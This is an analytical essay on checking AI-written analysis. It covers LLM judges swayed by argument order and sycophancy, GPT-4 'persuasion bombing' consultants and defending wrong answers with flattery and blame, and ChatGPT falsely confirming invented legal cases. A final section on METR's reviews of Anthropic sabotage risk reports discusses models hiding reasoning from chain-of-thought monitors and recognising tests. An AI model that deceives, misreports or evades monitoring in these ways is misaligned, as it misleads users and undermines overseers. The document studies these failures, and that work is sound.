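A judge who chooses the right side for the wrong reason will make mistakes when the weaker advocate has the better case. Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, the study of legal disputes mentioned earlier. They took 15 appeals that had divided real judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models of varying skill wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side, and 20 AI judges, some of them the same model with different settings, decided which side should win.

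The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate should win half the time if only the merits matter. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. These were hard cases without an agreed answer, so the experiment can't show how many decisions were wrong, but it does show that using a better advocate would often have changed the result.

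It isn't clear what the judges were responding to. Advocates who had seen the arguments from the real case did slightly better than the same models without them, so legal content counted for something. But all 20 judges tended to find GPT-4o the least convincing advocate, and neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. (The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 comparisons, so human opinion isn't a very firm standard either.)

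The order of the arguments also affected the verdicts. In a follow-up with the strongest and weakest advocates, swapping the order of the two sides changed the winner in 11% of cases for the most consistent judges and 58% for the least consistent. That last judge, a small model with minimal reasoning, seems to have been choosing more or less at random, although it had appeared independent in the main experiment because the advocates' skill affected it the least.

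Suttle and Lillis also gave each judge only one argument, against the side it had first favoured. The judges changed between 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 93% (a version of Qwen3-32B) of their decisions. For Claude models, the result depended heavily on how the argument was presented. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 11% of its decisions when given the case afresh with the argument attached, but 55% when a user made the same argument in reply to its earlier answer. The researchers attribute this difference to sycophancy, which matters less when two sides disagree and there is no single user to please.

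This makes a model's change of verdict weaker evidence that a manager's argument was good, although a manager who has argued against an unwelcome verdict may naturally take it that way. It is safer to give both arguments to a fresh session without saying which one is his.

### Borrowing from debate in a review

Consultancy experiments, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer, may exaggerate the danger of listening to one system. The consultant usually has to defend a wrong answer half the time, and an ordinary AI analysis should be wrong less often. But a critic required to argue against every analysis is also assigned a side, and when most analyses are sound, that side is usually wrong. The decision-maker shouldn't have to judge the critic's case without a capable reply to it.

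The original analysis is not a sufficient reply, because its author had not seen the objections. The manager's written answer is enough if he can argue as well as the critic. If he can't, the hospital can have a second copy of the critic's model draft the best defence of the plan for him to check and sign. One more turn for each side would make the review similar to the debates that helped people in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Those turns were short, and the hospital should keep its turns short too, with the documents attached for anyone who wants more detail.

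The two sides could also look for the point on which they disagree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that adversarial persuasion is too demanding for weak judges, and proposes that AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to smaller claims the judge can check. At the hospitals, both models might agree that the merger depends on how long urgent samples take to arrive on winter nights. The director could then have someone time the trips.

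Human and AI judges go wrong in different ways. People in Carro and colleagues' experiment lacked facts, became too confident after hearing one side, and gained nothing from discussion. Human judges need an opposing advocate, access to the evidence, and a chance to record an independent answer. An AI judge may already know the general facts but be swayed by the order of the arguments, their length, or the wish to please a user. Before relying on an AI judge, an organisation should ask it the question without any arguments, then give it both sides in each order in separate sessions. If the verdict changes with the order, a person should decide.

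## What happens when professionals check AI analysis at work

A manager who doubts an AI system's analysis may question it in the same chat. The model then responds to objections to its own work, while the manager has to argue against the analysis and judge the argument at the same time. Some management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) did this during a 2023 experiment, and researchers later studied the logs.

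### A case designed to mislead GPT-4

In the experiment, 373 consultants advised a fictional company on which of its clothing brands had the most potential for growth. They had notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial data. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. According to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the paper on the experiment, the researchers and BCG designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone just pasted in the instructions and documents.

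| | Chose the right brand | Average time | Coherence of the recommendation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| **GPT-4** | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| **GPT-4 and lessons in prompting** | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

About 85 of the 244 consultants with GPT-4 chose the wrong brand. If they had done as well as their colleagues without AI, about 38 would have chosen wrong. The lessons in prompting didn't help. The consultants who took them may have done worse than the other GPT-4 users, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

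The coherence scores came from graders who didn't know the right answer. GPT-4 raised these scores even among consultants who chose the wrong brand, so a high score was not evidence that a recommendation was correct. If a manager drafts his reply in a disconfirmation review with AI, it may likewise be well argued but wrong.

Consultants did better with GPT-4 on a different task, so these results don't show that it was bad for consulting in general. Another 385 consultants worked on developing and marketing a new shoe, some with GPT-4 and some without. Graders scored the work done with GPT-4 about 30% higher.

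### Arguing with GPT-4

In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues analysed the clothing-brand chats. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, puts the study's size at 72 consultants, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts it at 244. The larger figure matches the number of consultants who had GPT-4 for this case, 125 with the lessons and 119 without. The 72 are consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's answers.

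Walsh also reports that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts. That total probably covers all 244 people, because 72 people would each have had to send about 60 prompts in half an hour to reach it. The researchers, writing in Fortune (2026), mention nearly 5,000 interactions by 244 consultants. If the 72 were the only ones who tried to validate GPT-4's answers, about seven in ten of the consultants never did.

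The consultants challenged GPT-4 by checking facts, exposing inconsistencies and disagreeing directly, according to Skills4Good AI, a training company. For example, a consultant might have asked GPT-4 to recheck a growth rate, pointed out that an interview contradicted the spreadsheet, or argued for a different brand. The researchers then sorted GPT-4's replies by whether they appealed to GPT-4's own credibility, to logic or to the user's emotions.

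Walsh describes how GPT-4's replies changed as a consultant kept questioning it. It first added statistics and other information to support its original recommendation. If the consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised more effort and transparency, but kept the same conclusion. After still more questions, it used a wider mix of appeals. One reply blamed the consultant, apologising for "the confusion" and adding that the consultant seemed not to have supplied any financial data. The researchers call this escalation *persuasion bombing*. It included large amounts of data and analysis that nobody had requested, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*.

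Long answers take more work to check. A consultant who questions one growth rate and gets back a table of 12 more figures now has 13 figures to check.

The names of these tactics can make them sound worse than they are. An honest analyst defending a correct answer would also cite figures, compare the brands and apologise for small slips. GPT-4's persistence did harm here because the case had led it to the wrong brand. On a case it had got right, the same persistence might have stopped a consultant from talking it into a mistake. The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, says in its account of the experiment that people's efforts to improve GPT-4's output could backfire on tasks that suited it. A fair test would include both justified and mistaken challenges, much as *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tests models with corrective and misleading pushback.

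Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, doubts that the case had a single correct answer and compares GPT-4 to a student defending an approach against a professor. However, 84% of the consultants without AI chose the brand that the designers considered right, which suggests that the evidence pointed fairly clearly to it. (They all worked for the same firm, so some of this agreement may come from shared training.)

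The logs also can't show how much harm the arguing did. The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work with or without GPT-4, but the consultants decided for themselves whether to challenge it. Those who did may have been more careful or more confused than the others. To find out whether arguing with GPT-4 leads people to accept wrong answers, an experimenter would have to assign some people to check the analysis in the chat and others to check it elsewhere.

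Downes also objects, correctly, that the model is old. The consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and nobody seems to have published a replication with a current model. The original case might not work now, because a current model would probably notice that the interviews contradict the spreadsheet. In *Management consulting is not a thin wrapper on intelligence*, Moshtagi and Kapoor write that AI has improved dramatically at analysis but has been harder to train in judgment, such as deciding what questions to ask. A new version of the experiment would therefore need a harder case, perhaps one where the decisive fact isn't in the documents and someone has to ask for it.

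### Agreeing with the user but not changing the answer

This behaviour seems to conflict with evidence that models are often sycophantic and give in to a user's opinion. The chats suggest that a model can flatter a user and resist correction in the same reply. GPT-4 wrote "You are correct in your assessment" to one consultant and addressed users as partners, but it kept steering them back to its own recommendation.

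The two patterns may have different triggers. In many tests of sycophancy, the user suggests an answer before the model has given one, so the model can please the user by adopting it. The BCG consultants were questioning an answer GPT-4 had already given, with pages of supporting analysis earlier in the chat. A question like "Are you sure about this figure?" offers no rival answer to adopt, and the easiest way to satisfy the person asking is to supply more support. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 also defended its answers when consultants disagreed with it directly.

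Newer models don't always defend their answers like this. In Suttle and Lillis's tests on legal disputes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave up its earlier answer when a user argued against it. So a model may keep a bad answer under questioning or abandon a good one. Before relying on this kind of questioning, a manager could challenge the model on one answer he knows is right and one he knows is wrong. If the model responds the same way to both, he can't use its responses to tell good answers from bad ones.

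### Checking outside the chat

Randazzo and colleagues recommend that people check facts outside the chat, learn to recognise the persuasive tactics, and ask for neutral, academic answers instead of confident stories. They also want organisations to run "judge agents", separate AI systems that criticise another system's output. These agents are similar to the separate critic in a disconfirmation review.

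The study didn't test any of these remedies. No group in the experiment had a separate critic, and Ferrazzi and Smith's *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them* quotes the paper as saying only that effective validation "may" require parallel agents or other kinds of oversight. The better evidence for a separate critic comes from the experiments in which models were more likely to accept wrong answers that they or closely related models had written.

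A separate critic would also have needed the interview notes, because GPT-4's recommendation alone wouldn't have shown what the company's insiders had said. With the notes, it might have found the contradiction, but a critic that must always object would have objected to the right brand too, so a consultant would have had to go back to the notes either way.

The experiment does support a simpler precaution, which is to have someone work out the main answer without AI. The consultants who had no AI did best, and the chat logs point in the same direction. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI* divides the GPT-4 users into three groups:

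- *Cyborgs* (60%) worked with GPT-4 throughout, including by questioning its output.
- *Centaurs* (14%) did the analysis themselves and used GPT-4 for limited help. One asked it how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel.
- *Self-automators* (27%) pasted in all the material and took what came back.

Centaurs made the most accurate recommendations of the three groups, but they chose their own way of working, so they may have been better analysts to begin with. Still, for the hospital merger, one person could easily work out the courier times from the log before reading the AI's estimate.

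### Errors that outsiders found

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on an automated system that penalises people on welfare who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. The report cited academic works that don't exist, including a book attributed to a law professor at the University of Sydney, and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte and the department missed the invented sources before publication, and Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the same university, found them afterwards. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, and Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee.

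Someone could have found these errors by looking up each reference. A critic asked to argue against the recommendations might have missed them, since most of the AI reviewers in the earlier tests didn't open the sources that a paper cited. But checking sources would not have been enough either. Rudge noticed that the corrected version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which he took as a sign that the original claims had not been based on any particular evidence. The department said the recommendations were unchanged. Someone writing a counter-case could have asked what evidence each recommendation depended on, a question that would still apply if every reference were real.

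The same kind of failure reached court in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit in which a lawyer tried to check ChatGPT's work by asking ChatGPT. In 2023 Steven Schwartz used it to research a brief, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the cases it cited, several of which didn't exist. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it answered that it was. When he asked for its source, it apologised for the confusion and told him that the case was in the main legal databases. The BCG consultants got much the same response, an apology followed by the same answer in more detail. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, and the judge, Kevin Castel, fined Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm $5,000.

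The opponents in the New York case had good reason to look for mistakes, but they found the errors through an ordinary search. LoDuca could have done the same search before signing, without a counter-case.

Checking sources would have helped less at West Midlands Police and Krafton, where a case against the AI analysis could have raised evidence and arguments that the decision-makers had neglected.

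Scandals over AI-written documents may make invented sources look like a larger share of the problem than they are, because an outsider can confirm in a few minutes that a book doesn't exist, while missing evidence is much harder to notice. Suppose 50 reports contain invented sources and another 50 omit important evidence. If outsiders notice 20% of the first kind and 2% of the second, 10 of the 11 public failures will involve invented sources. Organisations that learn only from public failures will then put too much effort into checking footnotes.

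Public cases also can't show how often review works, because errors that colleagues catch before publication rarely make the news. But they do show what people do when no experimenter has told them to review anything. A laboratory study can measure how well participants check a citation, but it's unlikely to reveal that a lawyer will sign a brief without opening the cases it cites.

### Approval out of habit

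Even when a review is compulsory, people can do it with little effort. At BCG, 44% of the self-automators, or about one in eight of all the consultants with GPT-4, submitted its output without changing a word. The other self-automators made only superficial edits. The consultants knew their performance could affect their bonuses, and the task took about half an hour, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation. Some probably thought the output was good enough.

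People may check AI's work even less as it improves. The newsletter One Useful Thing describes an earlier experiment in which recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. A critic that is usually right could likewise lead a director to uphold its objections without opening the courier's log.

When a critic is often wrong, people develop the opposite habit and start to dismiss it. Hospitals have long seen this with software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. A 2006 research review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of these warnings. Many of those decisions were reasonable, because the warnings were often irrelevant to the patient. But a doctor who dismisses dozens of useless warnings can easily dismiss an important one.

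The same could happen with counter-cases. In the earlier example, 24 of the critic's 38 objections were to sound analyses. A manager who dismissed all 38 without reading them would be right 63% of the time and might not learn for years about the 14 flawed plans he had let through.

There is little field evidence from 2026 on whether this happens with AI critics. Ferrazzi and Smith write that many teams spend enormous amounts of time reviewing AI output and become more confident without their judgment necessarily improving. They base this on interviews with people who build and run AI systems at companies, and give no figures. Nobody seems to have tracked a required AI counter-case over months of real decisions to see whether replies become shorter or approvals faster.

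An organisation could measure this from its own records by tracking how long managers take to reply, how often their replies cite a document, and what share of objections the director upholds. A falling share could mean that the plans are improving, the critic is getting worse, or the director has stopped reading. To find out which, the organisation could occasionally slip an old analysis with a confirmed flaw into the director's pile, along with an objection that correctly identifies the flaw, and see whether she upholds it. Airports similarly test their baggage screeners with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary bags.

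## Review functions in intelligence agencies and banks

Intelligence agencies and banks employed people to challenge their own analysis long before language models wrote any of it. Their record covers years of real decisions, which no experiment on AI critics does yet. But the record is incomplete, because agencies keep most of their reviews secret and banks seldom discuss theirs until something goes badly wrong.

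### Israel's Devil's Advocate Unit

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, after Israeli military intelligence had rated an attack a "low probability". Bar (2024), a former senior officer in Israeli intelligence, writes in *7 October* that analysts were sure Egypt wouldn't fight without mobile air defences, and that they ignored information that Egypt's aims were limited enough to attempt without them. After an official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, military intelligence set up a small unit to argue against its own assessments. Israelis often call it *ipcha mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is likely".

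The unit's head, traditionally a colonel, reports to the director of military intelligence and not to the chief of the research department, whose work the unit criticises. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former chief of research, wrote in 2007 that the unit's papers went to the director and to all major decision-makers, and that it could examine dangers nobody else thought likely. But there is no public evidence that the unit could delay an assessment or require anyone to answer its papers.

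In late September 2023 the unit's head used that route. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* describes two notes, dated 21 and 26 September, that went to army and government decision-makers. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. The prevailing view was that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. He made the same case at an annual assessment session on 26 September, and the next day in front of the head of military intelligence. On 7 October Hamas led an attack that killed about 1,200 people.

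This account comes from a letter the officer wrote in December, when he had good reason to remember his warnings as clear. He is unlikely to have invented the notes, because many people received them and could have contradicted him. Their usefulness is harder to judge, because a "confrontation" could have meant rocket fire and the report mentions no warning of a mass invasion.

Bar writes that few if any senior intelligence officers challenged the assumptions about Hamas. That seems to contradict the officer's letter, but both could be right if the unit's head no longer counted as senior. Bar also writes that the unit had lost officers, its commander's rank had fallen, and it no longer mattered by October 2023.

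Israel had better evidence elsewhere, in a Hamas attack plan it had intercepted in early 2022. It put the plan in a shared pool of intelligence, but Bar writes that the right people never looked it up. The sergeant major who translated the plan listed the signs that Hamas was about to carry it out, and kept asking for a meeting. On 28 September her superiors agreed to hold one after the holidays, which was too late. According to IDA, a US defence research institute, a lieutenant colonel replied "It sounds imaginary to me" to warnings from an intelligence sergeant known as "V".

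The officer who could write to the government argued from diplomacy, while the analyst who had the plan couldn't get a meeting. The student groups that chose the wrong pilot had a similar problem because nobody had all the facts. A critic who has the right to address the leadership also needs the right to search the files, and junior staff need a way to reach the critic.

The unit's record may have been another reason to discount it. In 2008 its head at the time said its contrary assessments had seldom proved right. He gave one exception. When Israel withdrew from Lebanon in 2000, others predicted disaster, but the unit correctly expected the border to stay mostly quiet.

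Such a unit can be useful even if it is usually wrong. Suppose one in 20 of its warnings comes true, so a commander who ignores them all is right 95% of the time. Suppose also that keeping extra troops at the border over a holiday would reduce the harm from an attack by 100 times the burden of keeping them there. Keeping them there after a warning then prevents, on average, harm equal to five times that burden (0.05 × 100). The commander can think the unit is probably wrong and still keep the troops there. According to Bar, Israel thinned out its forces for the holiday.

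### Alternative analysis in US law

In the United States, the September 11 attacks and the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction led to a broader but weaker duty. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 requires the director of national intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies carry out *alternative analysis*, also known as red-team analysis, of the conclusions in their reports. The duty applies only "as appropriate", and it doesn't require a separate unit in each agency or a response from policymakers. The same analyst can therefore write both the main judgement and the alternative, which is a little like asking an AI model to review its own analysis in the same chat.

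Nobody has shown that this duty made American intelligence more accurate. Artner and colleagues examined a small number of reports and found that those using structured techniques, such as the analysis of competing hypotheses, considered a wider range of outcomes than the others. This is a difference in what analysts wrote, and they can list more possibilities without changing their conclusion.

In 2011, the CIA thought that Osama bin Laden was probably living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The National Counterterrorism Center had a small team look for other explanations. The team was less confident than the CIA's lead analysts, with estimates as low as 40%. President Obama treated the odds as about even and ordered the raid, which found bin Laden there. The review may have made him less sure without changing his decision, but it was still useful because it gave him a better understanding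 of the risk he was taking.

### Effective challenge

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on these models known as SR 11-7. Its guiding principle was *effective challenge*, which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. Under the guidance, effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

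- *Incentives.* Reviewers should be separate enough from the people who built the model, and have pay and a workplace culture that reward them for finding problems. People checking a model should have no stake in whether it passes.
- *Competence.* They need the technical knowledge to understand the model and criticise it.
- *Influence.* They need formal authority, standing in the bank and support from senior managers, so that somebody acts on what they find.

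Developers could do some of the checking themselves, as long as an independent person reviewed it critically. The guidance also called for control staff with the authority to restrict a model's use. The Devil's Advocate Unit seems to have had much less authority.

Even so, the arrangement failed at JPMorgan Chase within a year. In January 2012 the bank's investment office, which had been exceeding a risk limit, introduced a model that roughly halved its measured risk. The bank's model reviewers approved it. JPMorgan's investigation, published in 2013, found that staff ran the model by copying and pasting between spreadsheets, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. The investigators thought pressure to finish quickly might have made the reviewers more willing to overlook visible problems. The office lost about $6 billion on its trades that year, though the model was only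 one of the causes.

The reviewers had the skill to judge the model and the power to refuse it, so the problem was probably their incentives. Traders wanted to use the model, and a reviewer who held it up would have disappointed them. An organisation can't tell from its reporting lines whether its reviewers will do that.

### What the 2026 guidance keeps and drops

On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and uses similar terms to describe the people who carry it out. They should have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. Banks should still generally validate a model before first using it, although an urgent business need can justify an exception with extra controls.

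The new text no longer lists incentives as a separate condition. It does mention conflicts of interest between developers and reviewers, but it also states that good validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on how the bank organises it. This gives small banks useful freedom, but it also removes an argument that reviewers at large banks could have used to demand a separate reporting line.

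Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) describes the new guidance as shorter and less specific about how banks should do the work. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The biggest change is in enforcement. The agencies promise that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice, but by then a reviewer's objection may have gone unanswered for a long time.

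Examiners' enforcement powers are in dispute. Mondaq's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updates To Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted a formal definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice" in September 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the agencies to reverse recent policies that curb these powers, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

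### AI-written analysis in a bank

SR 26-2 doesn't cover generative or agentic AI. In a footnote, the agencies call these systems new and rapidly changing, and leave each bank to choose suitable controls under its ordinary risk management.

Most AI-written analysis would probably fall outside the guidance even without the footnote, because the agencies define a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates. If a bank's AI system writes a memo recommending the purchase of a smaller lender, and the memo includes a forecast of loan losses from a conventional statistical model, effective challenge applies to the forecast but not to the recommendation or the AI system's choice of which risks to mention. The bank's reviewers could therefore approve every number in the memo without anyone assessing whether the bank should buy the lender.

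The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative AI. They don't appear to have published it by early December. The FDIC published its own request in November, which FedScoop describes, but it concerns how the agency examines banks' information technology.

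On 4 November, the OCC issued a framework for its examiners on generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", following the federal government's new usage (OCC, 2026). One of the framework's sixteen components includes independent challenge. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026), some highly consequential, autonomous or fast-changing uses may need more independent challenge. Human reviewers may need the expertise, information, time and authority to reject or halt what the system does, and their review may not work if they have to approve actions too quickly to think about them. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that some principles from model risk management "may be instructive", with the degree of independence adapted to each use.

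None of this is binding. The OCC created no new requirements and doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published their own questions and risk tiers for examiners in September. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) observes that regulators are generally relying on existing principles instead of adding AI-specific requirements. So a bank may require a counter-case to an AI-written memo, and an examiner may ask who challenged the memo, but the federal guidance doesn't require anyone to write a counter-case or reply to one.

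Examiners may also pay less attention to written analysis than it deserves. The OCC suggests that a simple agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting, because risk depends on consequences and not on sophistication. That ranking is sensible for a routine letter, but the draft could also be the memo about buying a lender, which could help persuade the board to spend billions. A bank that applied the OCC's principle would rate the memo by the decision it supports.

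The OCC prepared the framework with help from AI and notes that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. Many organisations now check AI-written documents in roughly this way, which is different from having someone argue against them.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law focuses more on the people who oversee the system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The Act also names automation bias as something overseers must be able to remain aware of. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

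These powers are useful, but awareness is a weak defence. In the death-penalty experiment, asking students to be objective didn't help, but asking them a specific question did. The Act doesn't require overseers to ask such a question, or anyone to produce a counter-case. Its closest requirement is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, but neither has to argue that the match is wrong.

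The duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, Article 14 won't cover most of the analysis this kind of review is meant for. Analysing a plan to merge hospital laboratories, for example, isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

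### What a critic needs

| | Independence | Access to evidence | Power to delay | Duty to reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Devil's Advocate Unit** | Reports to the director, not the research chief | Inside the agency, but its reported warnings didn't draw on the attack plan | None known | None known |
| **US law of 2004** | An official ensures that reviews happen, but authors may write them | The agency's own intelligence | None | None |
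| **SR 11-7** | Reviewers with no stake in approval | The model, its data and its tests | Yes, by restricting use | Bank expected to fix problems |
| **SR 26-2** | Enough to stay objective | Similar, though suppliers may withhold details | Validation normally comes first | Suggests tracking responses |
| **Article 14** | Not required | Enough to understand the system's limits | Can override or stop it | None |

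Banks that followed SR 11-7 came closest to having all four, at least on paper. Banks benefit because a model has a clear starting date, so a reviewer can block its use before then. A major purchase or merger also has a clear starting date, which makes the bank arrangement easy to copy. The hospital group could rule that nobody signs the laboratory contract until the disconfirmation review is complete.

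Delay is less useful in intelligence, where an attack can come before a review is finished. The equivalent power would be to force a meeting by a deadline. If the translator of the attack plan, or the Devil's Advocate Unit on her behalf, could have demanded a meeting within two days, her superiors could not have put it off until after the holidays, though they might still have dismissed what she said.

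A reviewer who can delay decisions can also do harm. Managers lose good opportunities while they wait, and may learn to start projects before the reviewer hears of them. A fixed time limit helps, such as five working days for the objections and five for the reply. It should be paired with a named executive who can overrule the reviewer but has to record why. This arrangement also lets urgent decisions proceed within the rules, much as SR 26-2 allows a bank to use a model before validation if it adds controls.

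An AI critic can supply some of the competence that effective challenge needs, and it has no bonus at stake. But it has no standing in the organization, so managers can ignore it, as Kim could ignore ChatGPT's answer that the payment would be difficult to cancel. A person with enough rank has to press the objections that survive checking in her own name. If she reports to the manager whose plan is under review, the arrangement has the same weakness as JPMorgan's, however good the AI is.

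### When objection becomes a ritual

Many people doubt that a standing critic stays useful, because colleagues learn what the critic will argue, listen politely and carry on, and the record then shows that they considered the other side. The historian James Thomson, who had worked in the White House, described this in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). Officials periodically asked George Ball, a senior diplomat who opposed escalating the war, to give his view. Ball felt that he had done his duty, the others felt that they had been fair, and the escalation continued. Ball believed what he argued, but his colleagues made him a devil's advocate by treating his dissent as his role.

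Ritual criticism can lead to a worse decision than no criticism, because a counter-case in the board's papers may reassure members who might otherwise have hesitated over an unchallenged plan. AI makes this problem easier to create, since an organisation can now attach ten pages of objections to every proposal for almost nothing.

Defenders of standing critics can answer that most of the critics who were ignored had little power, and that the remedy is to give critics more. The Devil's Advocate Unit had lost staff and rank by 2023, and Ball could not delay a decision. I find this defence only half convincing, because a critic who is usually wrong, or right at awkward moments, is easy to cut back when budgets are tight. An organisation that creates such a role should expect its powers to shrink unless someone outside the team protects them.

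A better reply is to let the critic report that a plan has no serious flaw, so that an objection carries some information. The decision-maker should have to answer the strongest objection specifically and state what precaution she will take in case it is right. At the Israeli border, the precaution might have been to keep the troops in place for a week. Rotating the critic's job among respected staff may also help, since colleagues can't as easily predict what a new person will argue, and people who have done the job know how it feels to be ignored.

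No controlled trial supports any of these remedies. But an organisation can check whether its counter-cases have become a ritual by searching its files for decisions that changed in response to them. If 200 counter-cases in a row have led to no amended plans, extra precautions or delays, either the plans were remarkably good or decision-makers were ignoring the counter-cases.

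## Outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports

When an AI company argues that its models are safe enough to use, an outsider who tests the argument does much the same job as the critic in a disconfirmation review. In the best-documented recent examples, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, reviewed *risk reports* by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Unlike most intelligence agencies and banks, METR publishes its reviews and often explains how Anthropic answered its objections.

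These cases are better evidence about independent review than about AI-written analysis, because people appear to have written the reports, though AI systems supplied some of the evidence. The first report lists four Anthropic authors (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and METR's reviews of the next two don't mention any AI-written text. But when Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 would overlook bad behaviour by other copies of itself, an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, did most of the grading. An AI system also scanned Opus 4.6's training tasks for any that rewarded seeking power. The scan failed to run on 4% of them, so people did a basic check of those. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) recommends using several different models for such scans and having people verify the results, in case one model misses something important.

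### The 2025 pilot

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which it had already released. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own, such as poisoning the training data of later models. Anthropic concluded that the risk of such actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible.

One of the main arguments in Anthropic's risk report was that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Like many models, Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and people or other AI systems can read this *chain of thought* for signs of bad intentions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) objected that a model might act on a harmful aim without writing it down, especially if training had taught it to keep such thoughts out of its written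 reasoning.

METR had already sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, several of them about how training had affected the chain of thought. Anthropic first replied that it had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR discovered this by asking a specific question that someone had to answer. It couldn't have done so by reading the report more carefully, because the evidence was in Anthropic's records. A critic of the hospital merger could likewise ask the manager to confirm in writing that the courier times include night trips.

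METR calls an objection "significant" if it casts real doubt on a claim without overturning the report's conclusion. An earlier draft of its review had 6 significant objections and 17 minor ones. The final version had 3 significant and 9 minor objections, some of them new. METR agreed that the risk was low.

Anthropic also published a review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team. Such a team may have easier access than an outsider to the company's records, but its members work for the company whose argument they are testing. METR read a draft of the internal review soon after starting its own, so any agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between critics who have never seen each other's work.

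### A sound conclusion with a weak argument

In February 2026 Anthropic made a similar case for Claude Opus 4.6. METR separately rated how clearly Anthropic presented its evidence, how well the reasoning supported each claim, and whether METR agreed with the claim. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found significant problems with Anthropic's reasoning.

METR's first major objection concerned *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios, and a model that recognises them as tests may behave better than it would elsewhere. METR was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the tests. METR's second major objection was that, apart from a survey of 16 employees, Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of the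 model's abilities.

Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and sent METR a revised report on 3 March. METR then dropped two of its eight significant objections and six minor ones, but kept its objections about evaluation awareness and the survey.

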